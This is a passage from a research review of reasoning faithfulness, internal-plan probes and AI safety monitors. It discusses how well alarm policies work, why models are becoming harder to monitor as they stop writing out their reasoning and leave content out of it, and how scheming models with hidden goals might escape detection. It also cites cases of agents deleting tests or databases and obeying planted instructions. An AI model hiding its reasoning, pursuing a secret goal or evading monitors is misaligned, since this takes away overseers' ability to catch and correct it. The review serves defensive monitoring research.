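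Training for correct answers may reduce faithfulness. The researchers compared two 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. The faithful share fell from 60% to 46% for MiMo and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured faithfulness without planting errors. A strong language model marked which earlier steps each step of a solution logically needs. The researchers then estimated how much the model's predictions depended on those steps (D₂) and how much they depended on other earlier steps as well (D₁). They define

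unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

The score is high when a model depends heavily on earlier text that its stated logic does not use. Another measure, inefficiency, is the share of the model's total dependence that is on steps that don't lead to the answer.

They report the link with correctness as Cliff's delta, δ, which converts to an AUROC as (1 + δ)/2. For Qwen3-30B, the chance that a wrong answer scores as more unfaithful than a right one is:

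| Questions | Whole response | Final answer step |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.41 | 0.63 |

On the two maths benchmarks, wrong answers came with slightly less faithful reasoning overall but a slightly more faithful final step. Both differences were reversed on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which asks questions that combine several facts. Four other models also showed no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness, and inefficiency was not consistently linked to correctness either. These comparisons pool questions of different difficulty, so even a consistent link would not have been evidence that either measure predicts correctness within a task.

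Unfaithfulness in the final step did correlate with the model's uncertainty about its answer (rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80 across models and benchmarks). In Qwen3-30B, the final step also depended more on its supporting steps when the answer was wrong (equivalent AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.76). This may be because models rely more on their written reasoning when a question is hard.

### When the text carries the computation

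Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether difficulty has this effect. They took correct solutions, made one step wrong, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the model ignores the error and still gets the right answer, that step was decoration. If the model follows the error to a wrong answer, the text was carrying the computation. The table gives the share of continuations that followed the error, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets:

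| Model | Grade-school maths | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

In each model, errors spread more on tasks where it is less accurate. The reasoning-trained DeepSeek model's three results fit this pattern, although Jia and Mu describe it as a partial exception because its errors spread less on MMLU than on grade-school maths. It was also more accurate on MMLU. It follows errors much less often than the other two models, perhaps because it was trained to check its work.

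The type of error does not explain the trend. When the researchers changed only numbers, Gemma followed the error in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths and in 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Within MMLU, where the format is always the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for the global facts category.

Some of the rates based on the study's labels are too high. In a random sample of the BIG-Bench Hard continuations, people judged that 24% had followed the error, compared with 44% according to the labels. Their figures were 15% for MMLU and 0% for grade-school maths, so the trend remains but is less steep.

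These results agree with those of Boppana and colleagues. On easy questions, a model often has its answer early and doesn't need the text, while on hard ones the text helps to produce the answer. But the experiment tests only whether the text influences the answer. If altering a step doesn't change the answer, the model may have done the same calculation internally. Its original text would then have described the computation accurately without affecting it.

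A mistake in the text is therefore weak evidence about whether the answer to an easy problem will be right, but it is a good reason to doubt the answer to a hard one. An execution error after a sound plan is likewise a good reason to doubt the output.

### Judging which steps matter

Even when the text as a whole carries the computation, many individual steps may make no difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step as

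A = Q − V,

where V is the probability that the model will reach its original final answer if it continues from just before the step, and Q is the same probability just after it. They estimated each probability from 50 continuations, using maths solutions by small Qwen3 models.

In one geometry solution, the model wrote two sentences suggesting that it might have made a mistake, and they look almost equally important. The first was about the problem setup, and the probability of the model's final answer did not change. The second was about the coordinates of a particular point. The model then found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

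The researchers then asked language models to judge from the text which steps were important. Capable judges did better than a baseline based on how common such steps are, but fell far short of the best score that the noise in the estimates would allow. Fine-tuned judges came close to that score on solutions with wrong answers, but recovered only a small part of what was possible on solutions with right answers. All the judges were language models, so the study does not show how well people would do.

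Important steps were also less common on easy problems. Nearly all solutions to questions from AIME, a difficult school competition, contained at least one, while fewer solutions to grade-school problems did. This result supports Jia and Mu's conclusion without relying on planted errors.

### What an early decision predicts

An early probe reading can predict a model's answer even when that answer is wrong. The clearest evidence comes from Han, Kim and Jeon's test of Qwen3-8B. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, their probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time.

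The timing of a decision is more informative about correctness, because models tend to decide earlier when a question is easy for them. Du and colleagues found that in 61% of responses by Qwen3-1.7B in reasoning mode, the model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step onwards. At most 39% of responses were therefore wrong, and the model had committed to its wrong answer from the start in only 12% of those, or less than 5% of all responses. Early decisions were therefore right at least 12 times as often as they were wrong. The true ratio may be lower, because the researchers excluded the longest fifth of the responses, which may have been wrong more often.

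This advantage probably reflects the difficulty of the question, which also explains much of the success of probes that predict correctness. None of these studies compares early and late decisions on the same question, so it is unknown whether early decisions are more likely to be right when difficulty is held constant. On the Python question, an observer who trusted the probe's early reading, at 90% confidence, would have predicted an answer that R1 later abandoned.

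As with a planned rhyme word, an observer must check a decoded answer against something outside the model to find out whether it is right.

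## Using internal plans to monitor for unsafe behaviour

A safety monitor does not always need to know whether an answer is right. In plan-based monitoring, people or programs watch a model's internal or written plans in order to catch unwanted behaviour, and such a monitor can have two different jobs. One is to warn that a model is aiming at something it shouldn't, such as copying a password. The other is to warn that its work will be poor. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes both, since it expects monitors to detect mistakes as well as unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

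Most studies of detected plans and output quality bear on the second job, and their results are mostly discouraging. It is less obvious whether these results also count against the first.

### Harmful aims and poor work

As in the earlier example of deleting a user's files, a warning about a harmful aim is useful even if the model would have failed to carry it out. The monitor also doesn't have to judge the quality of the plan. For example, a company can decide in advance that its coding agents must not delete failing tests. The monitor can then compare a decoded target with a list of forbidden ones without predicting how the run will end.

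On this view, a detector that is useless for predicting quality could still be a good safety monitor. But a model can also do harm with an acceptable plan. An agent that plans to clear a temporary folder may get the path wrong and delete a customer database, even though its plan would look harmless. Only a monitor that checks the command itself or predicts execution errors could catch this.

A plan detector would also miss a harmful act that the model didn't plan. It could miss a plan stored at a position that nobody monitors, or read only a copy of the plan that the model doesn't use, like the one at Qwen3-32B's line breaks.

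These gaps probably matter more for some types of harm than others. Hiding a theft over several days takes many coordinated steps and would be hard to improvise, but a single destructive command takes no preparation. An alarm is also more urgent when the harmful plan could work, but if a monitor can't distinguish workable plans from hopeless ones, reviewers have to treat both as equally urgent.

The two jobs also call for different responses. Stopping the run is often enough when a model has an unwanted aim, but it achieves little when the model's work is going badly, and the monitor then has to get the model to do better.

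### When an accurate warning makes things worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that improving an agent's performance mid-run is difficult even with an accurate forecast of failure. Their monitor was a small language model that read the text of an agent's run, not the agent's hidden states, and predicted whether the run would fail. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training, but that figure pools steps from 21 tasks, so differences in difficulty between tasks may explain part of it.

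When the monitor put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's latest action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times per run.

Three rates determine whether this helps. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without the monitor, r the share of those runs that intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. The change in the success rate is then

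Δ = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

This is positive when p × r + p × d is greater than d, so intervention helps only if

p > d / (r + d).

If intervention spoils good runs at the same rate as it rescues bad ones, the monitor is worth using only when the agent fails more than half the time. The monitor's accuracy affects the formula only through r and d, by determining which runs the system interrupts.

Vasudev and colleagues tested three agents on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and on the household simulation ALFWorld. They tried four versions of the intervention, and the table gives the success rate with the best one:

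| Agent | HotPotQA, no monitor | HotPotQA, best version | ALFWorld, no monitor | ALFWorld, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

No version helped any of the agents on HotPotQA, where they usually succeed, and even the best version lowered MiniMax's performance by 25.5 percentage points. All three agents improved slightly on ALFWorld, where they nearly always fail. Qwen's gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but it is the best of four results, so it probably overstates the benefit.

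The researchers ran a pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The agent failed about 89% of the time, and intervention turned 12% of the failures into successes and 56% of the successes into failures. The failure rate above which intervention should help was therefore 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 82%. The agent's failure rate was higher than this, so the rule predicted a gain, and the full test confirmed it.

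The rule is arithmetic and can't fail, so the full test checked only whether r and d from a pilot carry over to new tasks. They did so only roughly. The pilot's figures imply a gain of 4.7 points at the pilot's failure rate and about 8 points at the full test's failure rate of 94%. The actual gain was much smaller, at 2.8 points. With a success rate near 11%, 50 tasks yield only about five successes per pass, which is very little data for estimating d.

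On HotPotQA, the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to answer correctly. After an intervention undid one action, the agent often abandoned the right answer and began an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions. In one comparison with Qwen, the success rate was 57% with no monitor, 51% with the monitor, and 49% with random interruptions at the same rate. Most of the harm therefore came from the interruptions themselves.

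Better prediction would help only a little. A perfect monitor would interrupt only runs that were going to fail, so d would be zero and the gain would be p × r. Vasudev and colleagues estimate this maximum gain at 4.0 to 7.7 points on HotPotQA, depending on the agent. Letting the agent finish two runs and always keeping the better one would add 6.7 to 11.0 points, though this also assumes perfect judgement.

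### A rare harm and many alarms

Most agents rarely do anything seriously harmful, so safety monitors work at failure rates far below those in these benchmarks. Suppose that 100 runs in a million are harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
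| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, although the detector's AUROC is 0.97. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 840 hours. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

If every alarm stopped the run, r would be 0.95 and d would be 0.01. The rule then requires a failure rate above 0.01 / 0.96, or about 1%, but only 0.01% of these runs are harmful. However, the rule gives equal weight to spoiling a run and preventing a harm, which makes little sense here. The detector stops about 105 harmless runs for every harmful one, which is worthwhile if it prevents the destruction of a hospital's records but not if it only prevents a rude reply.

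An operator can also send alarms to a second, more careful check. If that check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. The second check would help much less if both reacted to the same misleading features.

### From probe scores to alarm policies

A probe produces a score, and an operator has to choose the threshold at which that score triggers an alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used labelled examples to set the threshold, to keep the share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm below a chosen limit. This simple approach kept false alarms within the limit on maths solutions and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies.

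This kind of calibration cannot improve a weak signal. With false alarms limited to about 30%, a separate model trained to check each step caught more than 90% of Mistral-7B's wrong maths solutions. A monitor based on Mistral's confidence in its own tokens caught about half.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined whether probes with high AUROCs would make usable alarms. Gao fixed each monitor in advance, used separate data to choose thresholds for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%, and then measured how many positive cases the monitor caught on test data. The target, also fixed in advance, was to catch at least 80% at both limits. In the table, the first two monitors combine activations with text, and the last two use activations alone:

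| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an input involves high stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Whether an agent will obey instructions planted in a tool's output | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task | 0.874 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

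No monitor met the target. In the third result, a probe caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% limit, despite an AUROC of 0.922. The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks single attempts, whereas each case consists of up to ten attempts at the same task. A high score on any harmless attempt counts as a false alarm for that case, so the threshold has to exceed the highest harmless score in nearly every case.

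Repeated checks have the same effect in any long run. If a monitor has a false-alarm rate f at each of n independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If each check independently has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. In the example with a million runs, ten checks at a 1% rate would falsely flag about 96,000 runs, compared with 10,000 for a single check.

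Thresholds may also fail to carry over to new data. Gao's main probe for planted instructions caught 20 of the 38 harmful cases at the 10% limit, but it raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases with harmless attempts (18.7%). Gao calculates that this many false alarms would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test data were alike.

The browsing monitor had no valid threshold because there was too little calibration data. To be confident at level 1 − δ that the false-alarm rate is at most α, an operator needs at least

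m = ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

independent harmless cases. For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, m is 59, and Gao had only 23. By the same formula, a limit of 1 in 10,000, which the million-run example called for, would take about 30,000 independent cases. Even then, the operator would know nothing about how many harmful runs the monitor catches.

Activations may still be useful for monitoring despite these results. At the 5% limit, adding them to a text-based monitor raised the share of high-stakes inputs caught from 38% to 64%, and the share of refusals caught from 61% to 72%. The other two settings showed no clear gain, but both used the same 7-billion-parameter model and had few test cases. The 38 harmful cases fell just short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance.

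A monitor with a lower AUROC can be the better alarm. When Gao trained the refusal monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but it caught more refusals with fewer false alarms at the 10% false-alarm limit. A similar attempt at the 5% limit made detection much worse. Gao treats both experiments as exploratory.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

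To monitor models, developers have so far relied heavily on written reasoning, which is easier to check than activations. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring this reasoning for "the intent to misbehave" but warned that the ability to do so might be easily lost, and more recent tests support the warning.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than its researchers had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems in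 this way, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still have difficulty doing this throughout very long reasoning. This finding comes from tests with explicit instructions, and the institute gives no figures for how often models omit content in ordinary use. Monitors that see only a model's actions also miss more than they used to. 凤凰网 reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires extended reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

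OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the decline to several stages of development. Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, as can models with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they grow more capable.

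draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures. If the link is general, written reasoning will become less informative as a side effect of ordinary progress, even if no developer intends it.

Internal signals become more attractive when a model's reasoning no longer appears in its text, because that reasoning must still take place in the model's activations. OpenAI names activations and actions as other bases for monitoring. But the reasoning may be harder to find in activations. A probe that works while a model writes out its steps may fail once the same steps are compressed into the hidden states of a few tokens.

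### The case for watching internal plans

Hanna and Ameisen are mainly concerned about scheming, in which a model works towards a secret goal. Other researchers have induced models to scheme and caught them by reading their chains of thought. A model that could plan well without writing anything down might escape that kind of monitoring.

Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, so they don't present these models as dangerous. But planning ability increased with model size, and they conclude that it "merit[s] monitoring as models grow". A developer who waits to start monitoring until a model plans well enough to be dangerous will have had no chance to test the detectors on weaker models.

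They also suggest that newer training methods may encourage planning. During initial training, a model predicts each word of an existing text and then sees the correct word, whatever it predicted. If it wrongly expects "a" before "accountant", the text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake does not affect what follows. In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, the model has to continue from its mistakes, so it has more to gain from planning. Their experiments do not test this hypothesis.

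Internal monitors can also work before the model acts, and they reuse computation the model performs anyway. When Gao recorded the activations of one layer in a 7-billion-parameter model, processing slowed by less than 0.1%, not counting the probe.

Access to activations can help a monitor because its computing power is limited. Real monitors are often much smaller than the models they monitor, and a probe can use computation that the larger model has already done. With unlimited computing power, an observer who had a copy of the model and the text it had read could predict its behaviour just as well without being given the activations, because the model computes them from that text. Gao shows this formally. The gains on high-stakes inputs and refusals are what one would expect if probes have this practical advantage, although a stronger text-based monitor might have done as well.

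Current methods are far from able to detect a hidden goal. Hanna and Ameisen could trace a plan for "accountant" because it led to one particular word. A hidden goal might never produce such a word, so researchers would have to trace the causes of a broader action, such as a refusal or an odd suggestion. Few researchers have attempted this. Feature-level studies of open models with more than 8 billion parameters are still rare, partly because few large models have the auxiliary networks that the method requires.

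### What a plan detector should show before anyone relies on it

A high decoding score is not enough reason to trust a plan detector. Its developers should first establish four things.

- **The model uses what the detector reads.** Changing the representation should change the behaviour, which did not happen with the single-layer patches in the grid world. A signal without this support can still raise useful alarms, much as the length of a run can predict failure. But it may stop working when the inputs or the model change, and it cannot justify the claim that the model was planning something. Nor does passing this test mean that steering will repair the behaviour, as the clinical study found.
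- **It distinguishes harmful from harmless attempts at the same task.** A detector may otherwise learn only which tasks look risky. In Gao's development data for planted instructions, some cases contained both kinds of attempt. On those cases, adding activations to the text-based monitor made its ranking slightly worse.
- **It works on new kinds of input.** In the refusal test, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. Gao removed them, and the share of refusals caught at the 5% limit barely changed, from 72% to 71%. New requests of the same kind are an easy test, though. Hanna and Ameisen found that models plan for articles and for rhymes using different mechanisms, so a detector that works for one type of plan may miss another. Developers should also test against people who try to evade the detector, which Gao did not do.
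- **The response to an alarm does more good than harm.** Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without intervention to estimate r and d. For rare harms, such a pilot can measure only d. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, 100 ordinary tasks have about a 1% chance of including even one, so developers would have to stage harmful runs in a safe environment to find out how many the response prevents.
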